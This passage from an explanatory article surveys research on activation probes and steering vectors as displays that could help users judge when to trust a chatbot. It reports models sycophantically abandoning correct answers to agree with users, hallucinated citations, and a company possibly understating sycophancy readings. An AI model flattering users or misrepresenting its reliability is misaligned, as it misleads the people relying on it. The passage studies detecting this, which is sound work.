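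A gauge that only tracks a trait can still fail when the examples used to build it don't resemble real use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs of a dependable direction in the model's internal activity. The differences between individual examples with and without the trait should point in a consistent direction, and the two groups should overlap little along it. Developers can check both before they put a gauge on the screen.

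### An honest chatbot can be wrong

A larger problem is that personality traits are mostly the wrong thing to measure if the goal is calibrated reliance. An answer about rent can be right or wrong whether it sounds empathetic or robotic. Sycophancy is more relevant, and a reading that varied with each message could flag it in a particular answer, which the fixed warnings about flattery could not. But the interface labels the opposite of sycophancy "honest". A user who sees a long green wedge for honesty may think the answer is true, when at most it means that the answer isn't sycophantic. The 2025 display also had a wedge for "truthful", based on the hallucination direction, which had done worst in the researchers' own check.

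A display could use a direction for truth instead, but such directions work best on simple facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that these directions almost perfectly separated true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They became unreliable when judging a statement required several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. At some early layers, a probe trained on plain statements got their negated versions backwards, classifying true ones as false.

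Probes can also miss flattery. Ying and colleagues had a user who claimed to have a doctorate propose a wrong answer to a model. Probes trained on ordinary truths could barely detect when the model abandoned its own answer to agree, with an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well, so the model's internal activity contained the information, but developers would have to know to look for it.

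The clearest evidence that activations can be more informative than the output comes from probes trained directly on errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that slightly modifies the model reached 0.90. A method that asks the model repeatedly and compares the meanings of its answers reached only 0.71. The labels are imperfect, though. Claude produced them by searching the web, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

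The better probe catches about 70% of invented items when allowed to mark 10% of genuine ones too. In a document with 90 genuine items and 10 invented ones, it would mark 7 of the invented items and 9 of the genuine ones. A lawyer who checked only those 16 would miss the 3 invented items among the 84 left unmarked. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes use. They also tried making the model decline to answer when the probe gave a high reading, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

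The method also targets invented things more than false connections between real ones. The chatbot's mistake about rent was to apply a real rule to the wrong person, so the display might not highlight anything. However, the probes detected many wrong solutions to math problems, which suggests that they pick up more than invented names, but nobody knows how far this extends.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

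All of these displays ran on open models, whose activations anyone can read. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not give outsiders that access, so researchers need the developer's cooperation to test such a display on the chatbots most people use.

Developers can compute and display the readings without publishing the model, but closed access makes the display hard to check. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could understate sycophancy to make its product look safer, and users would have no way to find out. An outside auditor with access to the model could compare the displayed readings with the activations. Participants at the workshop Weaver describes also proposed incentives for companies to open their models and a right for users to see the traits a chatbot has inferred about them.

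When a closed model's activations aren't available, an open model can process the closed model's answer, and a probe can read the open model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that probes lose little accuracy on text from a different model, with AUC usually falling by 0.02 to 0.04. They do worse on text from larger models, possibly because a larger model states correct facts that the smaller one hasn't learned, so the probe can't identify them as true. This method could still give users a useful warning. But the open model receives only the text, so its activations can't reveal a state of the closed model that the text conceals, which was the original reason for reading activations.

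### What a test of reliance would look like

None of the three user studies measured calibrated reliance. A suitable experiment would give people questions with known answers and a chatbot that makes its own mistakes, and let them search the web. Independent graders would decide which answers were right, because using the probe's readings as the standard would repeat the weakness of the personality studies.

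One group would see no display and another would see marks from an error probe. A third should see the same number of marks placed at random, because any mark may make people more suspicious. As an invented example, suppose people accept 80% of unmarked right answers and 70% of unmarked wrong ones, but only 40% of marked answers, whether right or wrong. Suppose also that the probe marks 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

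| | Accepted right answers (of 100) | Accepted wrong answers (of 100) | Judged correctly (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80 | 70 | 110 |
| Marks at random | 64 | 58 | 106 |
| Marks from the probe | 76 | 49 | 127 |

Random marks also reduce overreliance, so without a group that sees them, researchers might credit the activations with an effect that any mark would have. A fourth group could see the model's stated confidence, to test whether reading activations helps people more than asking the model how confident it is.

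Testing a sycophancy dial requires a different task. Participants would first tell the chatbot their answer, and it would agree with some right answers and some wrong ones. If the dial works, people should reconsider more of their wrong answers without abandoning more of their right ones. The sessions should also be long enough for participants to see some misleading readings after many accurate ones, because people may find it hard to doubt a dial that has usually been right.
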